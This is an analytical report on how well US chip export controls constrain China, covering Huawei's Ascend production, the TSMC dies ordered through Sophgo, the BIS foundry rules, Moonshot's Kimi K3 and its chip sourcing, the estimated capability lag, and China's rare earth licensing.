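A foundry also needs a good yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random on the wafer, the yield is roughly

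*Y* = e^(−*DA*)

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. Large dies therefore suffer most. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 percent. The same defect rate would give about 18 percent for the 910C's dies, which measure 665 square millimetres, and 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre dies of its successor, the Ascend 950. Huawei probably shrank the dies because it expected SMIC to make more of them. Real yields can be higher, since designers can switch off faulty sections. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres below 50 percent and TSMC's at 90.

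The remaining steps are making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging it with the dies. China is relatively strong at packaging because its firms have done it for foreign customers for decades. HBM is the tightest limit on production in late 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce it in volume.

Huawei's own products are the best evidence of the HBM shortage. About half of the Ascends it plans to ship in 2026 are a version called the 950PR, which seems to use ordinary low-power memory and has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei sells it for reading the user's prompt, the part of inference that needs bandwidth least. Huawei would be unlikely to design its main product this way if it had HBM to spare.

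The House committee reported that SMIC had yet to make advanced processor dies at production volume, which would make SMIC at least as tight a limit on output as memory. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's plans for 750,000 950PR chips in one year. Even so, SMIC could become the main limit as the supply of HBM grows.

### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, researchers who had taken apart an Ascend 910B found that TSMC had made its main die. The die matched one that TSMC was producing for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to the House committee, Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were its own product and then diverted them to Huawei.

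A foundry delivers wafers and doesn't normally see the finished product. TSMC made what Sophgo had ordered, and the dies could then go to Huawei without TSMC's involvement, so the deception required no dummy goods or false labels.

The committee puts the number at nearly 3 million dies. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of more than 2 million, which they say went to "various Huawei shell companies". Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million. A 910C contains two of these dies, and Epoch assumes that about a fifth of chips fail in packaging. Two to three million dies would then be enough for 800,000 to 1.2 million 910Cs, or about 600,000 to 900,000 H100e.

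On these figures, the scheme could have supplied as much computing power as all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch's middle estimate. Much of China's "domestic" computing power would then have come from Taiwan. The share is uncertain because SMIC also made Ascend dies, and some of TSMC's may have been stored until memory was available.

TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it complied with the rules. It has since cut off other customers over similar concerns. It could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The usual legal maximum, twice the estimated value of the wafers, also comes to $1 billion.

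### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule for foundries and packaging companies, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which explains why the earlier guidance had failed. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a modest die and have another company package it into a more powerful chip. Contracts could forbid the foundry to study the design file, and even a foundry that studied it might not be able to tell how fast the chip would run.

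The new rule relies on things that are easier to check, such as the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows. Foundries must presume that any advanced processor die made at about 16 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if the designer has approved or provisional status. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia and Apple, and gave provisional status to others from Taiwan and various allied countries if the foundry reports on them every quarter. Provisional designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, according to a Federal Register notice.

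The other way was for a foundry or an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, with higher limits for chips without HBM. BIS barred companies headquartered in China from both approved lists because they might come under pressure to give false information.

The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo order. A 665-square-millimetre die needs only 45 million transistors per square millimetre to reach 30 billion, well below what a 7-nanometre process can fit. But transistor count is an imperfect guide to performance. The House committee warned that a Chinese designer could stay just below the limit, leave out HBM, and still get a chip that exceeded the performance thresholds.

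BIS largely closed this route to Chinese designers in November 2026, with the same rule that restricted rented chips. TSMC can no longer clear their designs by checking the technical details, so an advanced chip needs a US licence unless an exception applies. According to the Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below and will generally offer these customers only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. One source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect.

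Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, reports that the new controls also threaten chips outside data centres, including those for phones, televisions and cars, many of which use the 14- and 16-nanometre processes. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that BIS also restricted the fast-track route through approved packaging companies for designers in third countries, to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies there. 이 expects South Korean foundries and packagers to suffer.

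A shell company with a well-hidden Chinese parent could still deceive a foundry. TSMC now tells staff to examine customers' shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders from Europe, Japan and the United States. Similar checks failed in the server cases, but they have a better chance of working at a foundry, because very few foundries can make such chips and each design takes months of contact with the customer's engineers.

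### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four for the same year.

| Source | Year | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| US officials, cited by the House committee | 2025 | At most 200,000 |
| Huawei's reported target, cited by Blablová and Rahman | 2025 | 400,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, scenario | 2026 | 2 million |

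The low official figure may cover only what China's own factories could make, while Epoch counts every chip, including those with TSMC dies and Korean memory. Epoch's figure for 2026 matches what Huawei expects, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that even if output reached 4 million chips in 2027, Huawei's computing power would still fall as a share of Nvidia's.

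Epoch estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal 880,000 H100e, nearly as much as ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese-designed chips through 2025. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 23 million H100e. The table below splits Huawei's total by the memory each chip uses, counting an Ascend 950 as 0.5 H100e and a 910C as 0.76.

| Chip | Probable source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
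| 950PR | Chinese low-power memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Foreign memory therefore supports more than 40 percent of the computing power that Huawei will add this year. Most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Huawei cannot lawfully replace. Epoch inferred the smuggling figures from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls the result speculative.

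The table also shows that Huawei's new chip, the 950, is weaker on this measure than the older 910C. The 950 does handle 8-bit and 4-bit numbers more efficiently, and Huawei has made it easier to program. But by relying on SMIC, Huawei has had to accept smaller dies.

Epoch also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories could give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives the gap in output:

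73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

By 2028 CXMT should be making far more HBM, which would reduce the first figure to about 11. But Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would grow to about ninefold, so the overall gap would be roughly 100-fold. Huawei would then produce around 1 million H100e a year. On this forecast, more memory would help Huawei a lot, but the lack of EUV machines would increasingly hold it back.

Huawei plans to double performance with each generation until the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process adds only about 20 percent to transistor density, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more or larger dies in each package. From 2030 Huawei intends to stack processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding and is trying first on phone chips. The schedule is ambitious because each two-layer stack needs two good dies and is much harder to cool.

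For now, Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system of 384 910Cs, each about a third as powerful as an Nvidia Blackwell. Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips, so Huawei's has more than five times as many and nearly twice the total computing power. This makes Huawei more competitive in large training runs, but it doesn't increase the number of chips China has, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete the run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

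Comparisons with Nvidia can also understate the importance of Huawei's output, because the absolute amount of computing power matters more than the ratio for weapons simulations or surveillance. Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. That would be a small fraction of Nvidia's output, but at least four times all the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has today.

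### Measuring Huawei's campus from space

Researchers can check such estimates against satellite images without relying on company announcements. In a study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centres.

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building's roof indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units, estimated how much heat each type could remove, and converted the total into megawatts. AI servers need far more cooling than ordinary ones, so they excluded one zone whose buildings looked almost identical to the others but had few cooling towers. The remaining four buildings had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

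Satellite images showed signs that three buildings were running, based on water vapour above the towers and coloured "ghosts" on the fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes its picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of the site, assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are full, the reported rate for the area. That gives an estimated power use of 170 megawatts for the three buildings, and 216 once the fourth opens, probably in December 2026.

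The images can't show what is in the racks. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier, which gives 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. A 910B has half the power of a 910C, so the total is about

105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.38 ≈ 83,000 H100e

Their own figure, calculated from unrounded inputs, is 81,000, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Dividing 170 megawatts by 113,000 chips gives 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which is plausible.

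Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even at the top of the interval, the share would be only about 12 percent. China's big sites are therefore far behind even if the chip counts are off by a lot, provided that Cottier and Bye haven't missed a much bigger site. They searched China's main data-centre regions and found two sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

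The study is less useful as a check on Huawei's total production. The estimate implies that Horinger holds about 11 percent of all 910Cs sold, which Cottier and Bye consider plausible, but they took the sales figures from Epoch's own model. Records of the campus's electricity use or Huawei's server purchases would be a more independent test.

### Gaps in the controls on equipment and memory

Controls on finished chips would achieve much less if China could buy the machines to make its own. The EUV ban covers all of China, but the United States and its allies restricted many other tools only for particular Chinese factories. China spent $38 billion on equipment and services from major foreign suppliers in 2024, according to the House committee, and its share of ASML's DUV machine sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent. Five companies already under US restrictions were among the suppliers'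 largest customers.

BIS extended the controls to HBM and more equipment in December 2024 with its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Chinese companies expected the change and bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of the year. At eight stacks per 910C, that was enough for about 1.6 million chips before losses in packaging. These purchases largely explain why the HBM control had little effect until 2026.

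Restricting factories by name works only if officials notice them in time. The foundry Huali is preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai, according to a Reuters report that the committee cites, but its plant was not on the Entity List. The plant may already have the machines it needs by the time the US and its allies agree to restrict it.

Subsidiaries of listed companies are a related gap. The suspended rule would have covered many of them, because it applied to firms at least half owned by listed companies. The suspension is set to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). While the rule is suspended, a supplier can sell to an unlisted subsidiary unless the supplier knows the goods are meant for the listed parent or for a restricted use.

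Machines also need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese factories had used second-hand components and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to keep making 7-nanometre chips. American officials can't easily see where a machine is or who services it, because inspections require Chinese permission, can take months to arrange and take place under escort. The MATCH Act would extend the controls on key tools to the whole country and make servicing controlled tools in advanced Chinese factories a violation in itself.

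Some violations also involve suppliers' own subsidiaries. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, reports that in February 2026 Applied Materials, a Californian equipment maker, and its South Korean unit agreed to pay $252 million over sales to SMIC. Applied had feared losing $1 billion of business a year while it waited for a licence. It partly assembled machines in the United States and finished them in South Korea, wrongly believing that this put them outside the American rules. The penalty was BIS's second-largest ever but equalled only about three months of the sales at stake. BIS also fined the German company Exyte $1.5 million after its Chinese subsidiary failed to realise that some sales within China needed an American licence.

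Tighter American rules can shift sales to suppliers in other countries. Epoch lists tools for etching the vertical connections in stacked chips as controlled if they come from America's Lam Research, but not if they come from Japan's Tokyo Electron. In such a case, the American company loses business and China can still buy the machine. The EUV ban has worked much better because the Netherlands enforces it and no other country can supply a substitute.

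### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics say that the controls push China to build the industry they are meant to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links them to faster Chinese chip production and to efficient AI models developed in response to scarcity. The mechanism is plausible, and Jensen Huang uses similar reasoning to argue for selling to China. Companies cut off from Nvidia have to help Huawei improve its software, and Huawei gives SMIC the orders that once went to TSMC.

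Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted this industry anyway. China's "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015, and its 2017 AI strategy identified hardware as a weakness. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also describes an independent supply of computing power as one of Beijing's long-term aims. Beijing's reluctance to admit licensed H20s and H200s supports this view, because Beijing is protecting Chinese suppliers even when Washington is willing to sell.

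The reply shows that Beijing would have tried, but not that it would have moved as fast. Governments often announce goals that companies ignore while better imports are available. The controls probably raised demand for Chinese chips and made them harder to produce. For the most advanced chips, the second effect has been stronger so far. Huawei has enough buyers but too few chips, so more demand does little to raise output until it has more memory and better machines.

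Growth in Ascend sales is poor evidence for either side, because so much of it came from Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. A better test would count only chips whose dies and memory are both Chinese, and compare industries that receive similar Chinese subsidies but face different US controls. For example, if controls speed up substitution, the Chinese share of HBM production equipment should have risen faster after December 2024 than that of comparable tools that remained freely available.

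The machines that bond stacked dies give an early hint. The United States doesn't control them, and China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Yet the Chinese company Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. Critics would expect Chinese firms to buy foreign tools while they could, as they were evidently willing to do, but defenders would expect a Chinese substitute to appear even without a ban, as Naura's did. The buyers and Naura may also have been preparing for a ban they thought was coming. Investment plans and internal forecasts from before October 2022 would help settle the matter by showing how much Chinese capacity companies expected to build when they could still buy from Nvidia and TSMC.

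## Kimi K3: what Chinese developers achieve with less computing power

Washington restricts chip exports to slow Chinese AI, and the performance of Chinese models is a more direct measure of its success than chip counts. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, beat the best American models in a prominent coding ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was fairly typical of the reaction. US officials responded that Moonshot had used banned American chips. If they are right, K3 is better evidence of gaps in the controls than of what Chinese developers can do without American hardware.

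### How K3 compares with American models

K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its 2.8 trillion weights and run it. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, has users compare models' answers and vote for the better one. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol there in front-end coding, which means building the part of a website or app that people see. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 percent less.

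Votes on how a web page looks are weak evidence of how well a model does harder work. Moonshot admitted a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two American models, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

K3 did much worse in tests of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. The institutes also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen,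 2026) gives the average ExploitBench score for American models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, by users' votes | First | Behind K3 |
| ExploitBench score | 32 percent | 76 percent on average |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |

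The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do, not what ordinary customers can get from them. They also call the results preliminary. But the gap on ExploitBench is too wide for a few unlucky tasks to explain, and it is hard to reconcile with a general claim that K3 caught up with the American frontier in July.

### Which chips Moonshot used

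On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, which is built around the B300 chip, and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, he called this a breach of US export rules. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports that the company also bypassed Chinese import controls.

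The alleged purchase would have been a violation, but the rental alone probably was not, because BIS did not restrict renting abroad until November. It is also unclear how much of K3's training took place on these machines, because Kratsios said only "likely."

BIS opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and officials held preliminary talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. In November Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 B300 servers in China, where supplying them is illegal. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to Stan (2026) in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*.

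Moonshot did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Kratsios's accusations, which the Chinese embassy in Washington called "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Moonshot's staff have instead replied to a separate charge, that the company copied from Claude.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how many chips the main training run needed. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into blocks of which only a few work on any given token (a word or part of a word). It uses 16 of its 896 blocks at a time, or about 50 billion weights. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token. If Moonshot used 20 trillion tokens, a figure that one of its executives has mentioned in describing its methods, the total is

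6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10^24 operations

Running at 40 percent of their top speed, about 5,800 H100s or 2,300 B300s could do this in a month. The estimate leaves out the weights that every token uses, later stages of training, failed runs and experiments, so the total computation was probably several times higher. Even at five times the estimate, K3 would have used only about 1 percent of the computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to China for a month. The 32 disputed servers, at eight chips each, would have needed nine months for the basic run alone, so they would be more useful for experiments.

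So a well-connected company can still train one very good model despite a national shortage of computing power. The shortage limits how many such training runs Chinese developers can attempt and how much they can experiment beforehand.

### How developers make up for scarce chips

#### Better algorithms

Improvements in training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose control of AI development, gives estimates of the rate of improvement that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated it at about sixfold a year.

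Moonshot attributes K3's performance to this kind of progress. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports the company's claim that changes to the model's structure made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, also said that its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as others do from 40 trillion, which halves the cost of training. The two gains can't be multiplied to compare K3 with K2, because Moonshot had already used a version of the optimiser for K2. Moonshot has a commercial interest in both figures, but the claim of a 2.5-fold gain in about a year is not implausible, since it is below the sixfold estimate for the field.

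#### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that hundreds of fake accounts had held more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, which it linked to Moonshot. The exchanges covered skills such as reasoning, coding and tool use.

If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, an invented figure, the answers would total 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.03 percent of a 20-trillion-token training set. They couldn't replace the main training run, but they could be valuable afterwards, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and carry out long tasks, because good examples of such work are scarce and expensive to produce. At Fable's price of $50 per million tokens, 6.8 billion tokens would cost $340,000.

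Kratsios went further and alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build K3. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs. Huang had denied a day earlier that K3 was a copy of any existing model. The financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* that Randy Xia of Moonshot's team then joked that training K3 in the 15 days since Fable's release would have been a world record.

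Xia's reply makes it very unlikely that Fable accounts for most of K3's ability, but it does not rule out some copying. He counts from 1 July, while Axios dates Fable's arrival to June, and a developer can add copied answers in the last weeks of training. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Moonshot for releasing the weights, also conceded that distillation could not explain the model's performance. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models improve simply by learning from American ones.

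The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the hacking results may come from distillation, meaning training on American models' answers. Those models often refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn much more about web design than about breaking into browsers. But too little training on long, difficult tasks would produce the same pattern.

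#### Open publication

Published research lets a developer skip experiments that others have already run. Published weights can also save it close to 100 percent of the computing power for the main training run, but only if it is willing to build on an existing model.

American companies also benefit from Kimi. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding start-up Cursor used it to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. China's Ministry of Commerce therefore had some grounds for saying that American firms learn from Chinese models. The same statement flatly denied that Chinese firms distil American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, but Anthropic's figures make that denial hard to believe.

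When one Chinese company publishes the results of a successful training run, every other developer, university and government office in the country can use them. Chinese developers can't get everything from published work, however, because the leading American companies keep their best weights and many of their methods secret.

#### Concentrating chips

A country with few chips can still give one project plenty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, projected in December 2026 that the top five US developers average ten times the computing access of the top five Chinese ones. If the five Chinese developers pooled everything, the joint project would have half as much as an average American rival:

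5 × 1/10 = 1/2

Pooling computing power would shrink a tenfold deficit to a twofold one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) treats this as a serious objection to relying on America's advantage in chips. There is little sign of pooling so far. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance still compete, and a merged project would leave them with no computing power to serve their customers. Beijing's plan to reserve imported H200s for training at a few companies is a milder form of pooling.

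### What a tenfold deficit means in time

Algorithmic progress gives a simple way to convert a shortage of chips into a delay. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's computing power and both become six times as efficient each year. The Chinese developer reaches the American's present level when its algorithms have become ten times as efficient, which takes

log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

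By then the American developer has advanced further, so the lag stays at 1.3 years. The length of the lag depends heavily on the rate of progress. At threefold a year, the low end of Barnett's range, it is 2.1 years, and at sixtyfold it is about seven months.

The figure is probably too high for the present gap because it leaves out growth in the number of chips. If both sides' computing power also quadruples every year, in line with the doubling every six months that Ansari reports for leading models, the two effects together give 24-fold growth a year. The delay would then be log 10 / log 24 years, or about nine months.

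The assumption that both sides improve equally is less certain. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need chips, and AI models now do part of the research. Parrack argues that more computing power therefore lets a developer run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. If so, the American developer improves faster and the lag grows. Distillation and published research tend to shrink the lag, because following takes fewer resources than leading.

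The controls are responsible for only part of the deficit. Brookings points out that Chinese start-ups are also short of money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If Chinese developers would have had a quarter of American computing power without the controls and now have a tenth, the severity is 0.6, meaning the controls reduced their computing power 2.5-fold. At sixfold annual progress, that reduction accounts for about six months of the 1.3 years.

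### The gap in late 2026

Estimates of how far China trails in computing power agree fairly well. Parrack puts the American advantage at nine to one, and *America and China*, Dan Wang's essay for Freedom Frequency, puts it at about seven to one. Both ratios compare countries, while IFP compares leading developers, so the estimates need not match exactly.

The lag in capability is a matter of months.

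| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Best open-weight models against the frontier, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 against leading US models, overall | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight models against the frontier, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Wang, November 2026 | Leading US and Chinese developers | 6 to 9 months |

The CAISI figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The AISI figures come from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In a newer result from the same report, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, released in June. The lag between releases is about four months, or five if measured to November, when K3.1 Pro's weights became available.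 AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July.

These lags are close to the nine months calculated above, though the inputs are so rough that the match may be luck. The lags also compare only released models, so a developer that keeps its best model for internal use looks weaker than it is. American companies have more computing power to use such a model in their own research.

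### Training, deployment and small military uses

The controls only partly limit large training runs. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett. A company with money and contacts can assemble 10,000, but 100,000 is much harder to obtain without attracting attention. Moonshot is planning a considerably larger model, Kimi K4, and has been looking for more Blackwell chips to train it, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

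The shortage of computing power hinders mass deployment more than training, because every additional user requires more computing power, however efficiently the model was trained. Two days after K3's release, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because demand had nearly reached the capacity of its computing clusters. K3 is also expensive by Chinese standards, at $15 per million tokens of output against $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, though Fable costs more than three times as much as K3. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and argues that a country with ten times the computing power can employ proportionally more of them. On that view, China could match the quality of American models and still get far less work out of its own.

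This limit matters less abroad because K3's weights are open. A company in Brazil or California can run the model on its own Nvidia chips, so Moonshot can win users without finding hardware for them, though it earns less from them than it would from subscribers.

The controls do little to prevent small-scale military use. Stored at four bits per weight, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. That is about a third of the restricted chips that C4ADS found Chinese universities and institutes buying by tender in half a year. Running K3 well takes newer racks that cost $4 million to $6 million each, according to an analyst quoted by Morningstar, but an army can afford a few of them, and a small group of military analysts could tolerate slower answers. The military could also use Huawei's chips.

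The controls can still affect which models are available to an army with only a few servers. In July, such an army could download a model that completed one in ten simulated network attacks. If the controls delay stronger models by six months, they delay the army's access to them by about as long. Once a model's weights are public, restricting chips can do very little to prevent such small-scale uses, but it can still limit uses that need thousands of copies running at once, such as analysing a whole country's communications.

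### Failure or delay

If Kratsios's account is right, the controls failed to stop Moonshot from getting GB300 chips that it could not lawfully buy. The Thai machines show a gap in the rules more than a failure to enforce them. AISI's estimate of the lag also fell, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. That is a warning, because a lasting fall would mean that Chinese developers were finding ways round the shortage faster than it was growing, but one fall in a single field is not yet a trend.

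The export controls delay Chinese developers but don't stop them. Even if the controls worked well, strong Chinese models would keep appearing, including some that match American models from several months earlier. Moonshot's search for Blackwells is some of the best evidence that chips still constrain it, because a company that could do equally well with better algorithms would have little reason to take the legal risk.

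Within days of the November rule on rented chips, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot reportedly expects that losing all overseas access would double the time between its major releases. If each release brought the same improvement as before and American developers kept their pace, Moonshot would make six months' progress in a year, and its lag would grow by six months every year. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a milder forecast of a lag of up to nine months.

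Unnamed sources reported Moonshot's expectation, which assumes that the company finds no substitute for the lost machines, whether from Huawei or from smugglers. K4's release date will be an early test. At the old pace of about six months, K4 would appear around January 2027, though Moonshot may have done much of the training before the rule took effect. A delay until the second half of 2027 would fit the company's warning.

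## China's rare earth controls of 2025 and the truce that followed

China can also withhold goods that American industry needs. Its refineries process more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of seventeen metals used in magnets, lasers, coatings and chipmaking machines. In 2025 Beijing responded to American tariffs and technology controls by requiring licences to export many of these metals, and the two governments have since agreed to suspend their newest measures. Critics of the Trump administration say that this pressure made Washington soften its chip policy. The evidence for their claim is strong for one suspended rule, mixed for the H20 chip and weak for the H200 chip.

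### Why refining matters more than mining

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but an ore usually contains most of them mixed together, and they are hard to separate because they are so chemically similar. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with a solvent that takes up some rare earths slightly more readily than others. One round barely changes the mixture, so the refinery repeats the process many times.

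Suppose each round multiplies the ratio of one element to its neighbour by 1.5. Turning an equal mixture into one with 9,999 parts of the first element to one of the second takes

log 9,999 / log 1.5 ≈ 23 rounds

That is the ideal case, with only two elements. A real plant separates a dozen or more, has to clean the solvent, and can need hundreds of stages. It also produces acidic and sometimes radioactive waste. A country can therefore have a rich mine and still depend on China for refining. Until April 2025, the Mountain Pass mine in California shipped much of its output there to be refined.

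Most of the relevant demand for rare earths is for magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of those too. The strongest magnets contain neodymium, and manufacturers add dysprosium or terbium to keep them magnetic when hot. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) lists electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles among the magnets' uses. Some missile parts instead use samarium magnets, which tolerate even more heat, and yttrium coatings protect jet engine blades.

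An AI chip contains hardly any rare earths, but the machines that make it depend on them. Lithography machines use motors with rare earth magnets to position a wafer to within a few nanometres. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium compounds because the plasma would eat away most other materials. Data centres use rare earth magnets in hard drives and many cooling fans, and erbium to amplify signals in long fibre-optic cables. A cut-off would delay new tools and spare parts, but it would not stop a chip factory immediately, because the factory's existing tools already have their magnets.

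China controls gallium, germanium and antimony under separate rules with different dates. They are not rare earths, though they often appear in the same news stories. Gallium and germanium are used in semiconductor components, optical systems and telecommunications equipment, and antimony in flame retardants, batteries and some military technology, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

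### From licences to a truce

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium to any country. Neodymium magnets that contained dysprosium or terbium also needed a licence, although neodymium itself was not on the list.

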